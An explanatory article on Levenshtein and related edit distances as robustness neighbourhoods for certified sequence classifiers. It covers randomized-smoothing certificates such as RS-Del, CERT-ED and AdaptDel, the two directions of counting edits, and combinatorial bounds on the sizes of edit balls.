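# Edit distance as a robustness neighbourhood: Levenshtein balls and certified classifiers

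## What is edit distance, and what does it mean to certify a classifier over an edit ball?

Edit distance is the smallest number of elementary changes that turn one sequence of symbols into another. Spelling correctors use it to find words close to a mistyped one, and biologists use weighted versions to compare DNA or protein sequences. More recently, researchers have used it in machine learning security. A program that sorts files into malware and harmless software, or news articles into topics, reads its input as a sequence, and an attacker can add, remove or replace a few symbols to try to get a wrong answer. Edit distance measures the amount of tampering, so one can state, and sometimes prove, that tampering up to a given amount leaves the program's answer unchanged.

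A *sequence* is a finite ordered list of symbols drawn from an *alphabet*, a finite set of size q. An executable file is a sequence of bytes, so q = 256. DNA has q = 4. Text can be a sequence of characters, words, or tokens (the word fragments that language models read). The same sentence has a different length under each choice, so any statement about edit distance depends on what the symbols are.

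The three *edit operations* are deletion, which removes one symbol; insertion, which adds one symbol at any position, including either end; and substitution, which replaces one symbol with a different one. The *Levenshtein distance* between two sequences is the least number of these operations that turns the first into the second. Turning "kitten" into "sitting" takes three operations: substituting s for k, substituting i for e, and inserting g at the end. The distance is the same in both directions because insertions and deletions undo each other, and a second substitution undoes the first. It is at least the difference between the two lengths, because each operation changes the length by at most one.

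Levenshtein distance is named after Vladimir Levenshtein, a Soviet mathematician who worked on error-correcting codes. Berger, Waterman and Yu (2020), in *Levenshtein Distance, Sequence Comparison and Biological Database Search*, trace his starting point to Richard Hamming, whose codes corrected symbols that were received incorrectly. Hamming compared two messages of equal length by counting the positions at which they differ, which is now called the Hamming distance. Levenshtein (1965), in *Binary codes capable of correcting deletions, insertions, and reversals*, extended the theory to messages that lose or gain symbols. An English translation was published in 1966.

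That work already contained something like a robustness guarantee. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Code with correction of deletions and insertions*, adapted from an article by Levenshtein, gives the criterion. If distance counts only insertions and deletions, a set of codewords survives any s such errors exactly when every two codewords are more than 2s apart. The garbled versions of one codeword then never coincide with those of another, so the receiver can always recover the original. A code designer can choose codewords that are far apart, but someone building a classifier for real files or sentences has no control over how close together the inputs are.

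### Computing the distance

The usual way to compute the distance is to fill in a table of distances between prefixes of the two words, starting with the shortest and building up. Wagner and Fischer (1974) gave the standard presentation in *The String-to-String Correction Problem*, motivated by spelling correction, though several people in different fields discovered the same method independently between 1968 and 1975.

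Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of "kitten" and the first j letters of "sitting". Turning i letters into nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and by the same reasoning D(0, j) = j. For any other cell, consider what happens to the last letter of each beginning. Either the i-th letter of "kitten" goes (a deletion), or the j-th letter of "sitting" is new (an insertion), or the two letters correspond to each other, at a cost c that is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. The cheapest option wins:

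D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

| | – | s | i | t | t | i | n | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **–** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| **k** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| **i** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **t** | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **t** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **e** | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **n** | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

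The cell for k against s, for example, is min{1 + 1, 1 + 1, 0 + 1} = 1. Moving diagonally from there, the pairs i–i, t–t and t–t add nothing, e–i raises the count to 2, and n–n adds nothing. The final step to the right inserts g, so the bottom right cell gives an edit distance of 3. Each cell takes a fixed amount of work, so the running time grows with the product of the two lengths. Wagner and Fischer also let each operation have its own weight, since on a keyboard, for example, an A is more likely to be mistyped as an S than as a Y. Levenshtein distance is the special case in which every operation has weight 1.

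Comparing two given sequences is easy, but establishing robustness is harder because it concerns every sequence within some distance of a given one, and most of these are never written out.

### The ball, the adversary and the certificate

The *edit ball* of radius r around a sequence x is the set of sequences that at most r operations can produce from x:

B_r(x) = { x′ : dist(x, x′) ≤ r }

With characters as symbols, the ball of radius 1 around "cat" contains "at", "cut", "cart" and "cats", along with many non-words such as "cqt". The ball of radius 2 also contains "dot" and "coast". The same definition works if only some of the operations are allowed, which gives different distances and balls.

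The ball models an *adversary* whose only limit is a *budget* of r edits. The adversary starts from x, may pick any member of B_r(x), and wins if the classifier f gives that member a different label from the one it gives x. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), the paper that brought edit distance into certified robustness for sequence classifiers, assumes that the adversary has full knowledge of the model and unlimited computing power. If the guarantee depended on the adversary not knowing something about the model, it would no longer hold once the adversary found out.

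An *attack* is a search for one losing point, that is, a sequence x′ in the ball with f(x′) ≠ f(x). A single success proves that the classifier is not robust at x. A failed search proves very little, since a better one may succeed, and the record here is poor. Huang and colleagues recall that researchers broke six of the nine defences accepted at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2018 months before the conference opened, and another thirteen defences shortly afterwards. A *certificate* is a proof of the universal statement

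f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B_r(x),

and it therefore holds against attacks that nobody has yet invented. Because the alphabet is finite, so is the ball, and in principle one could obtain the proof by running the classifier on every member. For a radius of 128 bytes, Huang and colleagues put the cost of doing so above 10^308 runs. Certification methods exist to reach the same conclusion by other means.

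Certification methods are usually sound but not complete, in the terms used in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026). If a method certifies x, the prediction is constant over the ball, but it may also be constant when the method fails to certify x. The *certified radius* of x is the largest r for which the method can prove that the prediction is constant, so it is a lower bound on the true robustness. Successful attacks give an upper bound. If a method certifies radius 3 and an attacker finds a misclassified sequence at distance 8, the largest radius at which f is constant is somewhere from 3 to 7.

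A certificate also does not show that a prediction is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that when a model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The usual summary figure, *certified accuracy* at radius r, accounts for this. It is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. Suppose a test set has 200 inputs, the classifier labels 180 correctly, and 120 of those have a certified radius of 2 or more. Certified accuracy at radius 2 is then 60%, regardless of the certified radii of the 20 misclassified inputs. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, call the same quantity verified accuracy, a common term in work on methods that do not rely on sampling.

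Test sets contain clean inputs, but a deployed classifier may receive a sequence that somebody has already altered, and it has no access to the original. Levenshtein distance is symmetric, so if the received sequence is within r edits of the original, the original is within r edits of the received one. A certificate of radius r around the received sequence therefore covers the original as well, and the operator can trust the prediction when the certificate holds and set the input aside when it does not. This argument fails without symmetry, for example if the adversary can insert symbols but not delete them.

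### Why the balls used for images do not fit

Most work on certified robustness developed around images. An image x of fixed size is a list of d numbers. The adversary adds to it another list of d numbers, δ, whose size, measured by an ℓp norm, must stay below some bound. For p = 2, the norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The ball is the set of all x + δ where δ is within that bound.

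Neither half of this carries over to sequences of symbols. Addition can produce values that are not symbols. For example, Huang and colleagues consider adding the perturbation (−0.09, 0.07, 0.01, 0.1) to four bytes, written in hexadecimal as 78, 74, 2D and 00. The result is not a sequence of bytes, so no file could contain it. Rounding to whole numbers would not help much, because bytes with close values can have very different meanings. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, 74 begins an instruction to jump if two values are equal, and 75 begins one to jump if they are not.

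Every member of an ℓp ball also has exactly as many entries as x, so a file with one extra byte lies outside the ball at every radius. Even when the length stays the same, comparing position by position can make a small edit look like a large change because the symbols shift. The words "stable" and "tables" differ at all six positions, but deleting the first s of "stable" and adding one at the end gives "tables" in two edits. An attacker who inserts a byte near the start of a program and removes one near the end has also made two edits, and may have changed the symbol at nearly every position in between.

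Hamming distance fixes the first fault because it depends only on whether two symbols are equal, which is why most early certificates for discrete data used it. It keeps the second fault, since its ball covers an attacker who overwrites content but not one who inserts or deletes it. *CluCERT* (2025), a certification method for large language models, still defines its radius as the number of substituted tokens.

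Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite attacks on text classifiers from 2018 onwards that limited Levenshtein distance to keep the changes inconspicuous. Some defences before 2023 dealt with insertions and deletions, but only for small sets of rewriting rules or for unordered collections of points, where counting edits is much simpler. Huang and colleagues describe *RS-Del* as the first certified defence for sequence classifiers under edit distance. Abad Rocamora and colleagues followed with a deterministic method in 2025, and *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the *RS-Del* technique to inputs of different lengths.

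### Randomized smoothing

*RS-Del* uses randomized smoothing, which researchers first developed for images. Randomized smoothing turns an existing network into a new classifier that cannot change its answer abruptly, rather than analysing the network itself.

A *smoothed classifier* uses an ordinary model, the *base classifier*. Given an input x, it returns the answer that the base classifier is most likely to give on a randomly perturbed copy of x. The *confidence*, μ, is the probability that the base classifier gives that answer on such a copy.

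The votes are stable because the perturbed versions of nearby inputs overlap. If x and x′ differ in one place, a rough enough random perturbation will often erase that place, and the base classifier then receives the same input from either. The two sets of votes therefore largely agree. Suppose we can show that, for some kind of perturbation, r edits shift the probability of any class by at most 0.2. Then a class that wins with μ = 0.99 at x keeps at least 0.79 everywhere in the ball, which is still a majority, so the prediction is certified. The maximum shift depends on the perturbation and on r, but not on the inner workings of the base classifier, so the method applies to any model we can run, including one behind a paid interface.

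For images, the perturbation is random noise added to each pixel. Sequences need a different perturbation, so Huang and colleagues delete symbols at random, which protects against insertions and substitutions as well as deletions. Whatever the perturbation, the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier remains as fragile as before. Conventionally trained models perform poorly on perturbed inputs, so the base classifier is usually trained on perturbed examples.

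Inputs of realistic size have too many possible perturbations to compute μ exactly, so *RS-Del* follows standard practice and estimates it by sampling. The procedure first draws a batch of perturbed copies and takes the base classifier's most common answer as the prediction. It then draws a fresh batch, counts how often the base classifier gives that answer, and computes a lower confidence bound, a value that the true μ exceeds except with a small error probability α. The second batch has to be new because the first was used to choose the answer, and so tends to overestimate how often it occurs. The certificate uses the lower bound in place of μ. If the bound is too low to establish a majority, the procedure abstains.

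The number of samples limits how large a radius one can certify, even for an input on which the base classifier is unanimous. If all n copies in the second batch get the same answer, the exact lower bound is α^(1/n), which is always below 1. With α = 0.05, the bound is 0.970 for n = 100 and 0.997 for n = 1,000. Zargarbashi and colleagues give about 2,000 model runs per input as a typical figure. In their main image experiment, they used 50 runs to pick the label and 1,950 to compute the certificate.

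α is the chance that an unlucky draw of perturbations makes the lower bound invalid. When the bound is valid, the certificate covers every sequence in the ball, so α is not the fraction of the ball left unprotected. That chance refers to draws made after the input is fixed, so Zargarbashi and colleagues assume fresh noise for each query, unknown to the adversary when choosing the edits. Huang and colleagues' adversary also knows the source of randomness. This makes no difference to the exact majority answer, but an operator has only the sampled estimate, and someone who could predict the draws could look for an input on which that estimate is wrong.

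## Which sequences does each choice of operations reach?

The sequences a certificate must cover depend on which edits the adversary may make. An attacker who pads a file with extra bytes needs only insertions, and one who overwrites bytes in place needs only substitutions. An adversary may have any one, any two or all three of insertion, deletion and substitution, which makes seven possible sets. For each set O, the distance dist_O(x, x′) is the smallest number of operations from O that turn x into x′, or infinite if those operations cannot turn x into x′.

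### The seven operation sets

The word "aab" over the alphabet {a, b} is short enough for us to list everything one edit away.

Deleting one symbol from "aab" gives "ab" or "aa". There are only two results because removing either "a" leaves the same word.

Insertion gives "aaab", "aaba", "abab", "baab" and "aabb". There are four places to insert a symbol and two symbols to choose from, so eight insertions produce these five words. Three of the eight produce "aaab", because inserting an a before, between or after the existing a's gives the same word, and two produce "aabb".

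Substitution gives "bab", "abb" and "aaa".

Counting "aab" itself, the ball of radius 1 has 2 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 11 members when the adversary can use all three operations. The three lists cannot overlap because their words have different lengths, so dropping an operation removes only its list.

| Permitted operations | Lengths within r edits of a sequence of length n | Symmetric? | Size of the radius-1 ball of "aab" | Usual name of the distance |
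|---|---|---|---|---|
| deletion | n − r to n | no | 3 | – |
| insertion | n to n + r | no | 6 | episode distance |
| substitution | n only | yes | 4 | Hamming distance |
| deletion, insertion | n − r to n + r | yes | 8 | LCS distance |
| deletion, substitution | n − r to n | no | 6 | – |
| insertion, substitution | n to n + r | no | 9 | – |
| deletion, insertion, substitution | n − r to n + r | yes | 11 | Levenshtein distance |

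(Where r is larger than n, the shortest reachable length is 0.)

Navarro's *A Guided Tour to Approximate String Matching*, a survey of methods for searching text that contains errors, gives a general condition for symmetry. The distance is the same in both directions if every permitted operation has a permitted reverse with the same weight. Symmetry fails for the four sets that contain insertion or deletion but not both. With insertions alone, the distance from "ab" to "aab" is 1, but the distance from "aab" to "ab" is infinite because no insertion can shorten a string.

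The name "episode distance" for insertions alone also comes from Navarro's survey. It refers to searching a log for a series of events that occur within a short period, possibly with other events in between. If x′ contains all the symbols of x in the same order, the distance is the difference in length, because the adversary only has to insert the missing symbols. Otherwise the distance is infinite, because no number of insertions can turn x into x′. The same holds for deletions alone, with the roles of x and x′ exchanged.

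Adding substitution to either of these sets makes most of the infinite distances finite. An adversary with deletions and substitutions can eventually reach any sequence no longer than x, by deleting symbols until the length is right and then replacing those that differ from the target. With insertions and substitutions, the adversary can reach any sequence at least as long as x.

The lists for "aab" stay separate only at radius 1. From radius 2, the adversary can combine operations, and a deletion followed by an insertion restores the original length. For example, deleting the first a of "aab" and adding an a at the end gives "aba".

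### How the distances relate

Allowing another operation never increases the minimum number of edits between two sequences, so the Levenshtein distance, which allows all three operations, is never larger than any of the other six distances. The Levenshtein ball therefore contains the other six balls of the same radius. A Levenshtein certificate of radius r covers an adversary who makes at most r edits using any of the seven sets of operations.

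The LCS distance permits deletions and insertions but no substitutions. Its name comes from the longest common subsequence. A *subsequence* of x is anything that remains after deleting symbols from x, and the symbols that remain need not have been neighbours. The cheapest way to turn x into x′ without substitutions is to delete everything in x outside a longest common subsequence and then insert everything in x′ outside it. If ℓ is the length of that subsequence, then

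dist_LCS(x, x′) = |x| + |x′| − 2ℓ.

For "kitten" and "sitting", a longest common subsequence is "ittn", with four letters, so the LCS distance is 6 + 7 − 8 = 5. The Levenshtein distance is only 3 because it allows the adversary to substitute s for k and i for e in one operation each, whereas under the LCS distance each change takes a deletion and an insertion.

The same exchange works on any route. Replacing each substitution by a deletion and an insertion at most doubles the number of operations, so for any two sequences

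Levenshtein distance ≤ LCS distance ≤ 2 × Levenshtein distance.

The LCS distance between two sequences can be as small as their Levenshtein distance or as large as twice that distance. "Cat" and "cats" are at distance 1 under both measures, while "cat" and "cut" are at Levenshtein distance 1 and LCS distance 2. A certification method that handles only insertions and deletions therefore still gives some protection against substitutions. For example, a certificate of radius 10 in LCS distance is also a certificate of radius 5 in Levenshtein distance.

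Huang and colleagues' proof for *RS-Del* relies on this exchange to set the LCS distance equal to the number of deletions plus the number of insertions plus twice the number of substitutions in a shortest series of edits. In general, that sum is only an upper limit. Two substitutions turn "ab" into "ba", which gives a sum of 4, but deleting the a and reinserting it at the end takes one deletion and one insertion, so the LCS distance is 2. The error does not invalidate the certificate, because overstating the LCS distance lowers the confidence that the proof can guarantee at the neighbouring sequence.

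Hamming distance applies only to sequences of equal length. For those, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes a proof that the Levenshtein distance never exceeds the Hamming distance, because substitutions can fix every mismatched position, and insertions and deletions may allow fewer edits. At radius 1, the two balls contain the same sequences of the original length, since a single insertion or deletion would change the length. From radius 2, the Levenshtein ball can contain sequences of that length that the Hamming ball does not.

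A shift like the one between "stable" and "tables" opens a wide gap. Take

abababab and babababa.

The sequences "abababab" and "babababa" differ at every position, so their Hamming distance is 8. Their Levenshtein distance is 2, because deleting the first a of "abababab" and adding an a at the end produces "babababa". Over the alphabet {a, b}, a Hamming ball of radius 7 around "abababab" contains 255 of the 256 sequences of length 8. It excludes only "babababa", which a Levenshtein ball of radius 2 includes.

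For alternating words of length 1,000, the Hamming distance is 1,000 but the Levenshtein distance is still 2. So no fixed factor converts a Hamming certificate into a Levenshtein one, whereas a factor of 2 is enough to convert between LCS and Levenshtein certificates.

Between sequences of equal length, adding only deletions or only insertions to substitutions still gives exactly the Hamming distance. Without insertions, any deletion leaves the sequence too short, so the only way to turn "abababab" into "babababa" is to substitute all eight symbols. Similarly, without deletions, any insertion leaves the sequence too long. A shift needs both a deletion and an insertion, and an adversary with those two operations does not need substitutions.

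### The ball and the inverse ball

When a distance is not symmetric, "the sequences within r edits of x" can mean either the sequences that the adversary can make from x or the sequences from which the adversary could have made x. For example, an adversary allowed at most one insertion can leave "aab" unchanged or turn it into "aaab", "aaba", "abab", "baab" or "aabb". But if "aab" is the sequence after the attack, the original was "aab", "ab" or "aa", so the two sets share only "aab".

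Zargarbashi and colleagues separate the two by taking the adversary's side and then the defender's. The ball B_r(x) contains whatever the adversary can produce from x. The *inverse ball* is

B_r⁻¹(x) = { x′ : x ∈ B_r(x′) },

the set of sequences whose own ball contains x. Running the edits backwards turns each insertion into a deletion and each deletion into an insertion. The inverse ball is therefore the ordinary ball for the operation set with those two exchanged. The inverse of an insertion ball is a deletion ball of the same radius, and the inverse of a ball for insertions and substitutions is one for deletions and substitutions. For substitutions alone, for deletions and insertions together, and for all three operations, the exchange changes nothing and the two balls coincide.

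We need the ordinary ball when the inputs are known to be originals, as in a clean test set, and the inverse ball when they may already have been altered, as with a deployed classifier. Suppose spammers can add words to a message but cannot remove any, and a filter receives a message x. If someone tampered with x, the original was shorter. The operator needs to know whether the added words changed the filter's verdict, which requires a certificate over the shorter messages. A certificate over longer messages would only guarantee that adding more words to x leaves the verdict unchanged.

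Papers on edit distance certificates differ on the direction in which they count edits, even when they share most of their authors. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), which extends *RS-Del* to text with any number of classes, takes the defender's side. In its notation, x is the text that the classifier receives, x̄ is the original, and the ball around x contains every text that at most r edits turn into x. *AdaptDel* (Huang and colleagues) takes the adversary's side and writes the distance as dist(x → x̄) to show that the edits start at x. It notes that the distance is not symmetric when the allowed operations include deletion without insertion or the reverse, and that its results do not require symmetry.

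*RS-Del* contains both conventions. Its main text defines the neighbourhood of x by the number of edits from the neighbour to x. Its appendix on the malware threat model defines the set of files that an attacker can reach by the number of edits from x to the attacked file. The difference is easiest to see when deletion is the only permitted operation:

| Work | Direction in which it counts edits | Members of the radius-1 ball of "aab" when only deletion is permitted |
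|---|---|---|
| *RS-Del*, main text | from the neighbour to x | "aab", "aaab", "aaba", "abab", "baab", "aabb" |
| *RS-Del*, threat-model appendix | from x to the neighbour | "aab", "ab", "aa" |
| *CERT-ED* | from the neighbour to x | "aab", "aaab", "aaba", "abab", "baab", "aabb" |
| *AdaptDel* | from x to the neighbour | "aab", "ab", "aa" |

This affects how to read the published tables of certified radii. The *RS-Del* table has a row for each of the seven operation sets, and its derivation counts edits from the neighbour to x. The deletion-only row therefore covers neighbours longer than x. If x is the clean file, as in a test set, that row gives the certified radius against an attacker who inserts bytes, and the insertion-only row gives the radius against one who deletes them. *CERT-ED* uses the same arithmetic, but its row labels describe the attacker's edits because x is the text after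 the attack.

Confusing the two directions has little practical effect. The certified accuracies in the *RS-Del* malware study are for Levenshtein and Hamming distance, which are both symmetric. Its radius formula is also the same for deletions with substitutions as for insertions with substitutions, so the confusion gives a wrong radius only when the adversary is limited to deletions alone or insertions alone. In those two cases, it is safest to ignore the label and check whether the neighbours in the derivation are longer or shorter than x.

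### Two meanings of "Levenshtein distance"

In machine learning and text search, Levenshtein distance counts deletions, insertions and substitutions. Coding theorists, who established most of the known results on the sizes of Levenshtein balls, often leave substitutions out. Bar-Lev, Etzion and Yaakobi (2022), in *On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter*, use "Levenshtein distance" for the least number of insertions and deletions, and "edit distance" when they also permit substitutions. But Wang and Wang (2022), in *On the Size Distribution of the Fixed-Length Levenshtein Balls with Radius One*, use both terms for a distance that counts only deletions and insertions, so "edit distance" doesn't always include substitutions either. Levenshtein himself (1991) named the operations explicitly when he wrote about perfect codes in "the metric of deletions and insertions".

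Many of these papers also keep the length fixed, since the codewords they compare usually all have the same length n. Without substitutions, turning one such word into another takes as many insertions as deletions. The *fixed-length Levenshtein distance* is the smallest t for which t deletions and t insertions are enough. It is half the LCS distance, or n − ℓ, where ℓ is again the length of a longest common subsequence. *On the Fixed-Length-Burst Levenshtein Ball with Unit Radius* (Xi, Sun and Ge, 2025) defines the corresponding ball of radius t around x as the set of all sequences of length n that t deletions followed by t insertions can produce from x.

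A radius of 1 in this sense allows two operations. For "aab", deleting one symbol leaves "ab" or "aa", and inserting one symbol into either of those gives "aab", "bab", "abb", "aba", "aaa" and "baa". These six words include the three that a single substitution produces, because deleting a symbol and inserting another in its place has the same effect. They also include "aba" and "baa", which are two substitutions away from "aab".

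A "Levenshtein ball of radius 1" around "aab" can therefore have 11 members with all three operations, 8 without substitutions, or 6 if the length is also fixed and each pair of one deletion and one insertion counts as a single edit. For strings of equal length, the measures are still close, because the Levenshtein distance with all three operations is between t and 2t, where t is the fixed-length distance. Both bounds are reached at t = 1, where "cat" and "cut" have Levenshtein distance 1 and the shifted pair "abababab" and "babababa" has Levenshtein distance 2.

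Some papers specify a ball by the number of each operation rather than by name. *Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls* (2025) uses three parameters: exactly t insertions, exactly s deletions and at most p substitutions. Around a sequence of length n, every member of such a ball therefore has length n + t − s. The Levenshtein ball of radius r is the union of these smaller balls over all choices with t + s + p ≤ r. At radius 1 around "aab", over the alphabet {a, b}, one insertion gives 5 members, one deletion gives 2, and at most one substitution gives 4, including "aab" itself.

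## How many sequences lie within a given number of edits?

The size of the ball determines how much computation a brute-force proof of robustness takes, and researchers also use it to compare certificates based on different distances. Below, n is the length of the sequence x, q is the size of the alphabet, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n.

### Substitutions and insertions

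To change exactly i symbols of x, the adversary chooses i of the n positions and puts one of the q − 1 other symbols in each. The Hamming ball of radius r therefore has

Σ_{i=0}^{r} C(n, i) (q−1)^i

members, whatever x is. For "aab" over {a, b} and r = 1, this gives 1 + 3 = 4.

Insertions are harder to count because different insertions often give the same result. Levenshtein nevertheless proved that the number of sequences that exactly t insertions can produce also depends only on n, t and q:

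Σ_{i=0}^{t} C(n+t, i) (q−1)^i.

The formula is easiest to see when x consists of n copies of the letter a. Then t insertions can produce any sequence of length n + t that has at most t symbols other than a, and the sum counts these sequences by the number i of other symbols. *Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls* gives a short proof that the count is the same for every other x of length n. We read the longer sequence from left to right, looking for the symbols of x in order. At each position, one symbol is the one we are waiting for and q − 1 are not. If we rename the symbols at each step so that the awaited one is called a, we get a sequence built from n copies of a. We can reverse the renaming to recover the original, so the two sets have the same size.

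For one insertion into "aab", the formula gives 1 + 4 = 5. The insertion ball of radius r also includes sequences made with fewer than r insertions, so its size is the sum of the formula's values for t = 0, 1, …, r.

### Deletions and runs

The number of sequences that deletions can produce depends on x itself. A *run* is a maximal block of identical consecutive symbols, so "aab" has two runs and "aba" has three. Deleting any symbol from a given run produces the same sequence, and deleting from different runs produces different sequences, so one deletion can produce exactly ρ sequences, where ρ is the number of runs in x.

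With more deletions, the number of runs only gives bounds. Bar-Lev and colleagues quote Levenshtein's result that t deletions produce at least C(ρ−t+1, t) and at most C(ρ+t−1, t) sequences. Hirschberg and Regnier later raised the lower bound, which gives

Σ_{i=0}^{t} C(ρ−t, i) ≤ number of results of t deletions ≤ C(ρ+t−1, t).

The upper bound is the number of ways to divide t deletions among ρ runs. A sequence reaches it if its runs are long enough that no run disappears. For example, "aaabbbaaa" has three runs, and two deletions produce six different words. The sequence "aba" also has three runs, but two deletions produce only two words, "a" and "b", which is the lower bound.

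Deleting a given number of letters from a word with a single run, such as "aaaa", always gives the same result. Hirschberg and Regnier showed that a word gives the most different results when it cycles through the alphabet in a fixed order, as in "abcabc". With two letters, this is the alternating word, and t deletions from one of length n produce Σ_{i=0}^{t} C(n−t, i) different words. For example, three deletions from an alternating word of length 10 produce 64 different words.

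These bounds contain no power of q because a deletion does not introduce a new symbol. Deleting t symbols from a sequence of length n gives at most C(n, t) results, however large the alphabet. This helps a defender whose adversary can only insert, because every possible original can be reached from the received text by deletions. If the adversary inserted up to three words, a received text of 38 words has at most 1 + 38 + 703 + 8,436 = 9,178 possible originals. An operator could run a classifier on all of them and get an exact answer without smoothing.

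### The Levenshtein ball of radius 1

At radius 1, the results of the three operations cannot overlap, so we can add the counts:

| Source | Number of sequences |
|---|---|
| x itself | 1 |
| one substitution | n(q−1) |
| one insertion | (n+1)(q−1) + 1 |
| one deletion | ρ |
| **Total** | **ρ + 2n(q−1) + q + 1** |

For words of length 3 over {a, b}, the total is ρ + 9, so the ball has 10 members around "aaa", 11 around "aab" and 12 around "aba".

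When the alphabet is large, deletion produces far fewer neighbours than substitution or insertion. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues use the AG-News dataset, whose news items average 37.8 words, and assume a vocabulary of 50,265, taken from the language model RoBERTa. With that vocabulary, a 38-word text has 1,910,032 neighbours by one substitution, 1,960,297 by one insertion and at most 38 by one deletion. Including the text itself, the ball of radius one has at most 3,870,368 members. A classifier that processes 1,000 texts per second would need a little over an hour to check them all.

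The size of the ball also depends on the choice of symbols. For a text of 200 characters over an alphabet of 100, the radius-1 ball has fewer than 40,000 members, few enough to check one by one.

### Larger radii

From radius 2, different combinations of edits can produce the same sequence, and how often this happens depends on the pattern of symbols in x, so researchers use bounds instead of a simple exact formula. Charalampopoulos, Pissis and colleagues (2020) proved in *Unary Words Have the Smallest Levenshtein k-Neighbourhoods* that, among all sequences of length n, a sequence of one repeated symbol has the smallest Levenshtein ball, as Dufresne had conjectured in 2019. The number of nearby sequences matters in biology because BLAST, a widely used program for searching DNA and protein databases, generates the words close to each piece of a query, and their number affects its running time.

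The size of this smallest ball is not hard to work out. Let x be n copies of a, and consider a word of length n + j that contains i symbols other than a. If j is zero or positive, the cheapest way to make the word takes max(i, j) edits, because an inserted symbol can also be one of the i different ones. If j is negative, it takes |j| deletions and i substitutions. The word is therefore within r edits exactly when i ≤ r and i − r ≤ j ≤ r. For each such pair there are C(n+j, i) ways to place the different symbols and (q−1)^i ways to choose them. For r ≤ n, every Levenshtein ball of radius r therefore has at least

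Σ_{i=0}^{r} (q−1)^i Σ_{j=i−r}^{r} C(n+j, i)

members. For "aaa" and r = 1, the terms are 3 for i = 0 and 3 + 4 for i = 1, which gives 10 as before.

*Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls* proves a finer version of this result. With exactly t insertions, exactly s deletions and at most p substitutions, the adversary can always produce at least

Σ_{i=0}^{t+p} C(n+t−s, i) (q−1)^i

sequences, and a word with a single run gives exactly that many. Apart from the cases of insertions alone and substitutions alone, and cases where s + p ≥ n, every other word gives more. The size can therefore depend on x even when the adversary does not delete anything. One insertion gives five words from either "aaa" or "aba", and at most one substitution gives four words from either. But one insertion combined with at most one substitution gives 11 words from "aaa" and 14 from "aba". The finer result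 also implies the 2020 bound. For each length from n − r to n + r, take the minimum for the fewest insertions or deletions that reach that length, with the remaining edits as substitutions, and add up these minimums.

For a large alphabet, we can ignore nearly all of this sum. Each new symbol multiplies the count by about q, so almost every member of the ball uses all r edits to insert or substitute new symbols. When x is one repeated symbol, each such word is determined by its new symbols, their positions, and the number of insertions, which ranges from 0 to r. If n is also much larger than r², each number of insertions gives about as many words as the Hamming ball of radius r contains, so the Levenshtein ball of that radius is about r + 1 times as large.

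That factor is a minimum, and it is larger for ordinary text. Replacing the first letter of "aaaa" with X and inserting Y after the third gives "XaaYa". Inserting X at the front and replacing the third a with Y gives the same string. The same two pairs of edits turn "abcd" into different strings, "XbcYd" and "XabYd". When neighbouring symbols differ, the result depends on which of the r edits are insertions. There are 2^r ways to choose them, so the Levenshtein ball is about 2^r times the size of the Hamming ball.

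For a text of 38 words and a vocabulary of 50,265, the sizes are:

| Radius | Hamming ball | Levenshtein ball, one word repeated 38 times | Levenshtein ball, 38 different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,910,033 | 3,870,331 | 3,870,368 |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10^12 | 5.6 × 10^12 | 7.4 × 10^12 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 4.8 × 10^18 | 9.3 × 10^18 |

The radius affects the ball's size far more than the choice of distance. Going from radius r to r + 1 multiplies the size of the Hamming ball by roughly nq/(r+1), which is about 955,000 from radius 1 to 2 here. For the Levenshtein ball, the factor is between one and two times as large. The classifier that could check radius 1 in about an hour would need more than 200 years for radius 2.

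Fewer results exist on upper bounds. In *On the size of the neighborhoods of a word*, Chauve and Zhang (2025) proved that the *condensed neighbourhood*, which leaves out any word in the ball that begins with a shorter word in the ball, has at most (2q−1)^r n^r / r! members. For "aab" and r = 1, the bound is 9, and the condensed neighbourhood has four members ("aa", "ab", "bab" and "baab"), compared with 11 in the full ball. BLAST can use this smaller set because it looks for matches inside a longer text, and "aa" occurs wherever "aaba" does. A certificate needs the whole ball because a classifier may give "aa" and "aaba" different labels.

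### When the length stays fixed

The number of runs has a much larger effect on the fixed-length ball of radius 1, where the adversary makes one deletion and one insertion. Bar-Lev and colleagues give the size, which Sala and Dolecek first derived, as

ρ (n(q−1) − 1) + 2 − Σ_i (s_i − 1)(s_i − 2)/2,

where the s_i are the lengths of the maximal alternating segments, stretches such as "abab" that switch back and forth between two symbols. The first term is large because there are ρ possible results of the deletion, and each has 1 + n(q−1) possible results of the insertion. The other terms correct for words that appear more than once. The formula gives 4 for "aaa", 6 for "aab" and 7 for "aba".

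Ball sizes vary widely for longer words. With two letters and n = 1,000, the ball around a word with one run has 1,001 members, the largest ball has about 957,000, and the average over all words is about 500,000. Wang and Wang showed that most words have balls close to the average size. Their proof uses Azuma's inequality, which bounds how far a quantity that depends on many random choices is likely to stray from its mean. Xi and colleagues report that He and Ye later proved a similar result for radius 2, and that the general case with more deletions and insertions remains largely unstudied.

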